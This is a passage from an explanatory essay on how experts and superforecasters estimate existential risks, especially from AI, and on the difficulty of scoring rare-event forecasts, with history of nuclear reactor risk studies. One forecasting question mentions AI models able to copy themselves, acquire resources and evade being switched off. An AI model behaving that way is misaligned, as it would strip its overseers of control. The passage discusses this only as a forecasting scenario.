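| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
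| Catastrophe, natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 2.2 |

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true when the gaps are measured in percentage points. AI experts put the probability of extinction 2.6 points higher than superforecasters did, and nuclear experts put it only about half a point higher. As ratios, the two gaps are almost the same. Karger thinks ratios matter more to someone who multiplies a probability by the size of the loss, and percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level such as 5%.

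The ratio was largest for engineered pathogens, though the teams never debated that question. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that FRI asked it only in surveys before and after the main tournament. FRI's funders had worried that discussing it might spread dangerous information.

Karger had expected that experts might be more worried about everything, but the agreement on extinction from other natural hazards persuaded him that they weren't. The row for natural pathogens supports the same conclusion. The blogger Scott Alexander observes in *The Extinction Tournament* that the groups gave similar forecasts where good past data existed, as with global warming or the number of health emergencies that the World Health Organization declares, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

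This is decent evidence against the idea that experts are just gloomier in general. It is weaker evidence that they know something about AI that superforecasters don't, because people who worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI risk. The earlier estimates in FRI's background material may also have made the two groups' forecasts more similar.

### Testing the natural-hazard forecasts

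Of the forecasts in the table, only those for natural hazards can be tested against the geological record. An average interval of 17,000 years between magnitude 8 eruptions gives a 0.46% chance of one in the 78 years to 2100. If eruptions accounted for the superforecasters' whole 0.05% chance of a natural catastrophe, about one such eruption in nine would have to kill a tenth of humanity. Given the uncertainty in the eruption rate, that fraction could be anywhere from one in thirty to one in three. None of these fractions is absurd. Asteroids more than 1 km across contribute very little, because the chance that an undiscovered one hits by 2100 is about 0.0006%, regardless of how many people it would kill.

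The extinction forecast of 0.0043% is equivalent to 1 in 1.8 million a year, which is below the tightest of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' survival bounds, 1 in 870,000. Adding natural diseases raises the forecast to 1 in 1.3 million, which is still below that bound. But the bounds are only upper limits, so a forecast of 1 in a trillion would also have been consistent with them.

The forecasts can also be checked for consistency, since the yearly risk from asteroids and eruptions should hardly change over a century. The superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction from natural hazards by 2030, 2050 and 2100 work out to average yearly risks of 1 in 2 million, 1 in 2 million and 1 in 1.8 million, which is impressively consistent for people who mostly don't study geology. Their estimate of the yearly extinction risk from AI rises from 1 in 8 million before 2030 to about 1 in 14,000 in the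 second half of the century, and no record exists that could show whether that rise is right.

### How far individuals disagreed

Medians don't show most of the disagreement among forecasters. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Vasco Grilo pooled the answers of about 160 participants, leaving out the zeros. The table shows his annual rates converted into chances of extinction by 2100.

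| Hazard | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1.1 million | 1% | 37% | 390,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 140,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 5,700 |
| Natural hazards other than disease | 1 in 6.6 million | 0.005% | 1% | 66,000 |

The lowest non-zero estimate for AI was about 1 in 100 billion, and the highest was 92%. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

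Individual forecasters disagreed more about natural hazards (the last row) than about nuclear war, even though natural hazards have the best data. The near-identical medians of experts and superforecasters therefore don't mean that everybody had taken the geological evidence into account. At the 95th percentile, the implied rate is 1 in 7,800 a year, almost twice the loosest survival bound of 1 in 14,000. At that rate, the odds against humanity lasting 200,000 years would be about 160 billion to one. One forecaster put the probability of extinction from natural hazards by 2100 at 50%, which may have been a typing error or a way of saying they had no idea. Forecasters at the top of the range could argue, as Baum does about solar storms, that modern life has made us more vulnerable, but the effect would have to be very large to justify their estimates.

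Because these answers vary so widely, the method of averaging them greatly affects comparisons between hazards. Using medians, Grilo's figures imply that AI is about 200 times as likely as natural hazards to cause extinction in an average year. The ratio falls to about 120 with geometric means and to only 14 with ordinary means, because a few very high estimates for natural hazards dominate the ordinary mean.

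### Pessimism about everything

FRI also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. Temperament is one possible reason. Another, which Karger suggests, is that people have different views about how fragile the world is and whether governments respond well to danger, and they apply those views to every hazard. The risks may also be linked. Someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build should raise both estimates, and doing so wouldn't be a bias.

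Another possible explanation is that people use small numbers differently. If one person writes 0.1% for "very unlikely" and another writes 0.0001%, and each does so for every hazard, estimates for different hazards will be correlated even if nobody holds a general view about the world.

A natural hazard could serve as a benchmark for the forecaster instead of for AI. Suppose one person gives natural hazards 0.1% and AI 1%, and another gives them 0.0001% and 0.1%. The first has the higher estimate for AI but thinks it only ten times as dangerous as nature, while the second thinks it a thousand times as dangerous. Dividing each person's AI estimate by their own estimate for natural hazards would remove much of the effect of a general habit of giving high or low numbers, so the result would be more informative about AI.

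General pessimism probably explains much of the variation between individuals, but it can't easily explain the gap between the groups. If the experts were just more pessimistic in general, they should also have given a higher median for natural hazards.

### People who predicted others well

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every hazard. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people.

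If skill at predicting others goes with skill at predicting the world, these lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar gives a reason to doubt them, which is that both groups were about equally good at predicting experts' views, and superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so those whose own view is common tend to score well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. But this can't fully explain the scores, because the best superforecasters gave estimates well below even their own group's median.

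### Why so few people changed their minds

The median forecasts changed only a little after four months of argument. AI experts began at a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and ended at 3%, while superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Some of the change may have come from dropouts rather than persuasion. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and if the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind. Karger doubts that this affected the final figures much, since the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

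Karger (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, calls the failure to converge the tournament's most puzzling scientific result. In a later paper, Karger and colleagues argue that it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a belief that AI will become dangerous later, so it gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

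Participants offered more mundane reasons. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and had forgotten the reasoning by the time feedback came more than a week later. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames, and another participant kept wishing for a call instead of a comment thread. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others read like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one exchange, an expert cited Ord's estimates and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one random philosopher.

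Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the debate across 59 questions instead of focusing on a few central disagreements. In his account, which Alexander quotes at length, he also says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. He saw only a small part of the tournament, but if he is right about that part, the label "AI expert" overstates what some participants knew.

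FRI chose its experts from about 500 applicants, many of whom came through its own professional networks, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ord belongs to the same movement, and experts who had absorbed his ranking of the risks would produce the pattern in the table, including the agreement on natural hazards, even if they knew no more about AI than the superforecasters. This explanation fits the nuclear experts less well, since their 0.55% is more than five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

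Selection may also have worked in the other direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told Karger that they declined because they thought the experts were wrong.

A separate survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Knowing the arguments may raise concern, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to read about AI safety. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

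### Following up the disagreement

To find out whether more effort would reduce disagreement, FRI ran a second study with 22 people that covered only AI. Eleven were sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, with a median estimate of 0.1% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The other eleven were worried about AI and had a median of 25%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the worried group. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant about 30.

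They still barely moved. Karger thinks they did come to understand each other's arguments, which makes lack of engagement a poor explanation.

FRI also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. Participants forecast dozens of possible events and said how each would change their estimates. By their own predictions, the most useful event would close about 1 percentage point of the 25-point gap. For example, sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. That finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. But a 1% chance of a 0.9-point rise adds less than 0.01 of a point to the change they expected in their estimate. Several such events together might do more, and FRI could not ask about every combination. It is also unknown how well people predict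 their own changes of mind.

The groups agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Sceptics put the chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%. Sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. A very bad outcome meant either extinction, or a fall of at least half in the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when AI becomes dangerous.

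Answers from a survey after the XPT support the same conclusion. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, their estimates for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, respectively. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from about nine for extinction by 2100 without the assumption to a little over two for extinction by 2200 with it.

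The remaining disagreement was harder to measure. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the arrival of humans, which drove other species to extinction. People argue over both reference classes when they look for a base rate, and eighty hours of discussion did not settle which one AI belongs to.

### Forecasts since 2022

The XPT ended just before the release of ChatGPT. FRI called back a few participants in May 2023, and Alexander reports that they mostly kept their forecasts. Metaculus users, by contrast, had raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022.

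The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In its results, superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In the XPT, experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and both groups put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The two surveys use different definitions, and the newer question asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. FRI has corrected an error that readers found in how it first reported another LEAP question that depended on the panel's later judgement.

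The newest comparison of risks across causes comes from a survey in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT, under two assumptions about how fast AI advances by 2030. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

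| AI catastrophe by | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress | XPT AI experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% |

If the two LEAP cases are equally likely, their figures for 2100 imply a risk of 6%, half of what the XPT's AI experts estimated. LEAP asked different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The difference matters little for a comparison with asteroids, because even the slow-progress figure is 40 times the XPT superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe from natural hazards.

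If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. FRI also calculated AI's share of that risk for each expert, which avoids the problem of dividing one median by another. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

The experts disagreed about what belongs in that share. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others thought the main non-AI dangers were large in their own right. A pandemic from a pathogen that someone designed with an AI's help could count as either an AI or a non-AI catastrophe, but an asteroid impact could only count as non-AI. The survey had no separate question about natural hazards, so the XPT's 2022 figures remain the ones to compare with the geological record.

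## Whether a track record shows who judges rare risks well

AI experts in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did, and months of argument did not bring the two groups to agree. An outsider might therefore trust whichever group has predicted other things better. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and FRI compared those answers with the forecasts from 2022.

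### The first 38 answers

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests exam knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension.

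| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts had given each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of those ratios. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so together they may be little stronger evidence than a single result.

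Experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A habit of expecting fast progress in their own field would explain both these errors and the experts' results on AI, where it would look like insight rather than wishful thinking.

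Across all resolved questions in their own fields, experts scored almost the same as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

This weakens a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor trust superforecasters more than subject experts, to the extent that they trust anyone's numbers, because earlier research found that the experts forecast worse. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy also sides with the superforecasters, partly because of track records, though he calls that evidence scant. He cites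 a study in which academics and superforecasters were about equally good at guessing the effects of interventions, but superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the answer.

FRI also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the risks by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Skill may still matter, because 38 questions, several of them about the same trend, give a noisy measure of it, and noise pushes any correlation towards zero. But these scores don't support either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate.

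AI has progressed faster than superforecasters expected, which justifies expecting faster progress from now on. Their estimate of extinction risk rose more than fourfold when FRI asked them to assume AGI by 2070, so anyone who relied on their original estimate has a reason to raise it, perhaps severalfold. But test scores and Olympiad medals have little bearing on whether people could control a much more capable system.

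Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. FRI says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. A forecaster who applied the no-change rule to catastrophes would give each one a zero chance and score perfectly until one happened.

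More forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

More answers help much less when the events are rare. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true chance of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower, even if it is 1 in a million. The true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better score?

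The number of forecasts needed to show who judges rare risks well depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score penalises a forecast by its squared error. The logarithmic score penalises it by −ln *f* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't, where *f* is the forecast probability. Narayanan and Kapoor put the number at roughly a trillion with the Brier score and a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

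These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, like two students who sit different exams. G's floor only matters on the 1% of questions with a true chance below 1%. Call the floor *e*, so *e* = 0.01. On a question whose true chance *p* is below *e*, G's expected logarithmic penalty exceeds F's by about

*p* ln(*p*/*e*) + *e* − *p*

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, this comes to *e*²/4, or 0.000025. But each forecaster's penalty varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 20,000 times that gap. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors. Putting them back gives about 2 billion forecasts each with the logarithmic score and 2 trillion with the Brier score.)

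If F and G answer the same questions, nearly all of this noise disappears, because they get identical scores on 99% of them. The difference between their penalties on a question then has a variance of about *e*²/4, so its standard deviation is *e*/2. After *N* questions, F leads by *Ne*²/4 on average, with a standard deviation of (*e*/2)√*N*. If the lead follows a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

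*Ne*²/4 = 1.645 × (*e*/2)√*N*

*N* = (3.29/*e*)² ≈ 108,000

About 1,080 of those questions have a true chance below 1%, and only about five of those events happen. A total that depends on five events doesn't follow a bell curve closely. Allowing for that raises the answer to about 140,000 questions. These include about 1,400 rare events, of which about seven happen.

| Score | F and G answer different questions | F and G answer the same questions (bell curve) |
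|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2 billion each | 108,000 |
| Brier | 2 trillion each | 81,000 |

A habit of overestimating rare risks can be detected with enough questions, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it is "simply empirically undetectable". An organiser who asked only about events with chances below 1% could detect G's overestimates with 1,100 to 1,400 questions. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of a long list of independent events whose true chances are 1 in a million. Usually none of the events will happen, and after 300 questions without one, the evidence is 20 to 1 against the 1% estimate.

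The number of questions required grows quickly as the chances shrink, though. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 in favour of 1 in a million takes about 30,000 questions on which the event doesn't happen, and the whole XPT had 172 questions. The events also have to be independent and numerous, which extinctions can't be. An organiser could ask about thousands of rare floods and bankruptcies to find out who judges small probabilities well, but someone would still have to argue that this skill carries over to AI, which is the reference-class problem again.

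### The cost of going too low

Logarithmic scoring does heavily penalize very low forecasts for events that then happen. If an event happens after a forecast of 1 in a million, the penalty is 13.8, compared with 4.6 after a forecast of 1%. When the event doesn't happen, the lower forecast's penalty is smaller by only about 0.01, so a forecaster who says 1 in a million instead of 1% needs more than 900 events not to happen to offset one that does. A forecast of zero for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

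Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range, which would inflate estimates of AI risk. In a footnote, they specify that reporting the mean gives the best score. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in a million. The mean is 0.5%, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 10,000.

The 0.5% doesn't seem inflated, because it is the probability at which this person should be willing to take either side of a bet on the disaster. But someone who hears only "0.5%" can't tell that it comes almost entirely from the possibility that the higher figure is right.

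### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Few forecasters have records long enough to show whether anyone can predict events decades ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from some who do. In 1988 and 1997, these specialists and non-specialists estimated the chance that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes.

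Nuclear specialists clearly did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier penalty of 0.034 against 0.057. When they put the chance above 50%, their warnings were false 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists.

So people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, at least when the subject changes slowly. But the groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also picked subjects where change was uncommon but far from rare. A change occurred within 25 years in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

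The answer scale could not show how well forecasters judged probabilities below 5%, because it went up in steps of 10% and forecasters were told to round such probabilities down to zero. A forecaster who thought an event had a 4% chance gave the same answer as one who thought it had a 1 in a million chance. Zero made up 65% of all answers.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat. Specialists put it at 5% within ten years and the others at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. The specialists' logarithmic penalty would have been 3.21 and the others' 2.63, so a single event would have changed which group looked like the better judge. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%.

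### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

In 2022 Nassim Taleb, known for his work on rare and extreme events, and his co-authors called the whole research programme on superforecasters a "masquerade". They said it used sports-like tournaments to judge extreme risks, when it should have used more rigorous tools such as extreme value theory. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that they never set out to judge extreme risks. American intelligence agencies had sponsored their tournaments to improve short-term forecasts, and the questions covered events that their writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

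They also concede much of the statistical point. They expect their methods to improve forecasts less as events get rarer, with the benefit falling towards zero, and say nobody knows how rare events must be before it disappears. They show the value of skill on ordinary questions with illustrative curves, in which superforecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms on 50% of non-threats, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters.

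That advantage is useful when half the threats are real. If only 1 in 1,000 is real, almost every alarm from either group is false. An alarm from the superforecasters has about a 1 in 600 chance of being right, and one from ordinary forecasters has about a 1 in 800 chance.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that Taleb can't do without probabilities. He accepts that some warnings are frivolous, and calling a warning frivolous means judging it too unlikely to act on. Without such judgements, anyone with a worst-case story, about genetically modified crops for example, could veto a technology. If people make these judgements anyway, it is better to make them openly and try to improve them.

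Like Hickman's defence of numbers, this supports stating a probability but doesn't show that the probability is accurate. Taleb's preferred tools don't show this either, because extreme value theory needs a record of smaller events to extrapolate from, and nobody has one that runs from AI incidents to extinction.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring, which FRI used for the XPT's long-run questions, can be used without waiting for the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* why it might still draw out careful answers. In their example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Each would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling.

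The three players win the prize by agreeing on any of the three numbers, so if they all answer zero without doing any serious work, none of them gains by changing their answer. But if everyone knows that one player always does the work, the other two can win only by doing it too. In a real tournament, the organisers split forecasters with good records into two teams and reward each person for getting close to the other team's median.

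The argument assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, but forecasters in the XPT still disagreed after four months of work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the true risk from AI, because there is so little evidence to find. They add that the tournament's published medians now give later forecasters an easy number to agree on. Someone who expects the others to say 0.4% does best by saying 0.4%, whatever the real risk.

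Information that only one person has creates a similar problem, because using it would move their forecast away from everyone else's. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 0.5%. The argument doesn't extend to a specialist's judgement that others don't share.

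The evidence for reciprocal scoring is also weaker than it looks. In the experiment with known answers, members of the public tried to match superforecasters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is closer to a different method, scoring people against a good outside estimate, than to having forecasters predict one another. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody could observe the true effects, so the study mainly demonstrated how to use the method, although Narayanan and Kapoor count it as a test that reciprocal scoring passed.

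### Forecasting an epidemic that AI helps to cause

Forecasters can sometimes get feedback on the steps that might lead to a disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top general forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

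Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By their own account, the experts should then have raised their estimate most of the way to 1.5%. The epidemic record can't show whether that would have been right. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so it would take about 250 years without one to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

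In a later experiment on a more practical step, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Before the results came in, 77 people predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*.

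| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, although the groups were too small for the differences to be statistically significant. In the earlier study, people expected AI to pass a virology test later than it did, but in this one they overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in the lab. Someone who responded to the first error by raising every forecast about AI would have done worse in the second study.

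How well forecasters predicted the trial had little to do with how likely they thought a major human-caused outbreak was. The median estimate for such an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% among all forecasters and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. The middle half of all estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so knowing who predicted the trial well does little to resolve the disagreement.

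Of the 65 people who took a second survey after learning the experiment's results, 26 lowered their outbreak estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together, which did not happen in the XPT. Parry and colleagues had also shown the participants each other's forecasts, so some may have been responding to those instead of the results.

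### Low probabilities and AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has planned for years to test better ways of asking about rare events, and still listed this as future work in September 2025. It does not appear to have published any results by December 2026. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a comment on the plan, suggests measuring how reliably each forecaster handles small probabilities and giving the better ones more weight. That would reduce the influence of people who type 1% when they mean "almost never". But a person can understand what 1 in 10,000 means without knowing whether it is the right estimate of the risk from AI.

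EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A million questions is enough to check whether a crowd's small probabilities are accurate, but few individuals answer more than a tiny fraction of them.

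AI systems can answer far more questions than any person. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that FRI found in July 2026 that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark of ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks they now equal or beat the best people on such questions, and that researchers need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. An AI forecaster could easily make the 140,000 forecasts needed to tell F from G, but somebody would still have to write the questions and wait for the answers, and no answer could show whether the system was right about extinction.

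## Reactors, colliders and AI: using natural hazards to decide what risk is acceptable

Track records don't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe, and companies are building AI anyway, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable without knowing how large the risk is. Americans faced that problem with nuclear reactors in the 1970s, and physicists faced it with particle colliders around 2000. Both times, people compared the new risk with impacts from space to argue that it was small enough to accept.

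### One hundred reactors and a meteorite

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, badly wanted a probability for a reactor disaster. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that a 1957 study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, but described its likelihood only as "exceedingly low". The AEC published neither of the two probability estimates made for an update in the mid-1960s. For the first, contractors working from scarce operating data could say only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. The second, which mixed data with judgement, put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year.

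In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed answering the question "How safe is safe enough?" by comparing the risks and benefits of each technology with those that people already lived with. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) then ordered a study that would make such comparisons possible. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it, and it took 60 people three years. After Congress abolished the AEC, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400.

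Rasmussen's team used event trees to trace thousands of ways a failure could release radioactivity. They used fault trees to work out how often each safety system would fail, from the failure rates of pumps, pipes and valves and the errors of operators and maintenance crews. They then combined the possible releases with different kinds of weather and numbers of people nearby, which gave 140,000 combinations.

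The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year, but most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. The estimated chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more was 1 in 100 million a year for one reactor and 1 in a million a year for all 100.

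| Event in the United States | Chance per year of 100 or more deaths | Chance per year of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The table gives reactors and meteorites the same chance of killing 1,000 people, but only because it leaves out delayed deaths. Rasmussen's team counted only early deaths because nobody had figures for delayed deaths from the other hazards. Elsewhere in the summary, they estimated that an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That is about 5,000 cancers over 30 years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 a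 year. If even a fifth of those cancers were fatal, reactors would be about 100 times as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people.

WASH-1400 left it to a wider part of society to judge whether the risk was acceptable. The people who publicised it were less careful. In 1974 the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that the reactor figures were highly uncertain, whereas anyone can work out the odds of a poker hand (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

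### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the regulator asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and said it should be used more widely. But they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they were sure that its stated uncertainty was much too small.

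Nobody knew how to add up the errors, some of which made reactors look safer than they were and others more dangerous. Rasmussen's team had understated the risk by not dealing properly with common causes, where one fault disables several safeguards together. Lewis and colleagues were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. The calculations overstated the risk by leaving out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency and by using cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation throughout.

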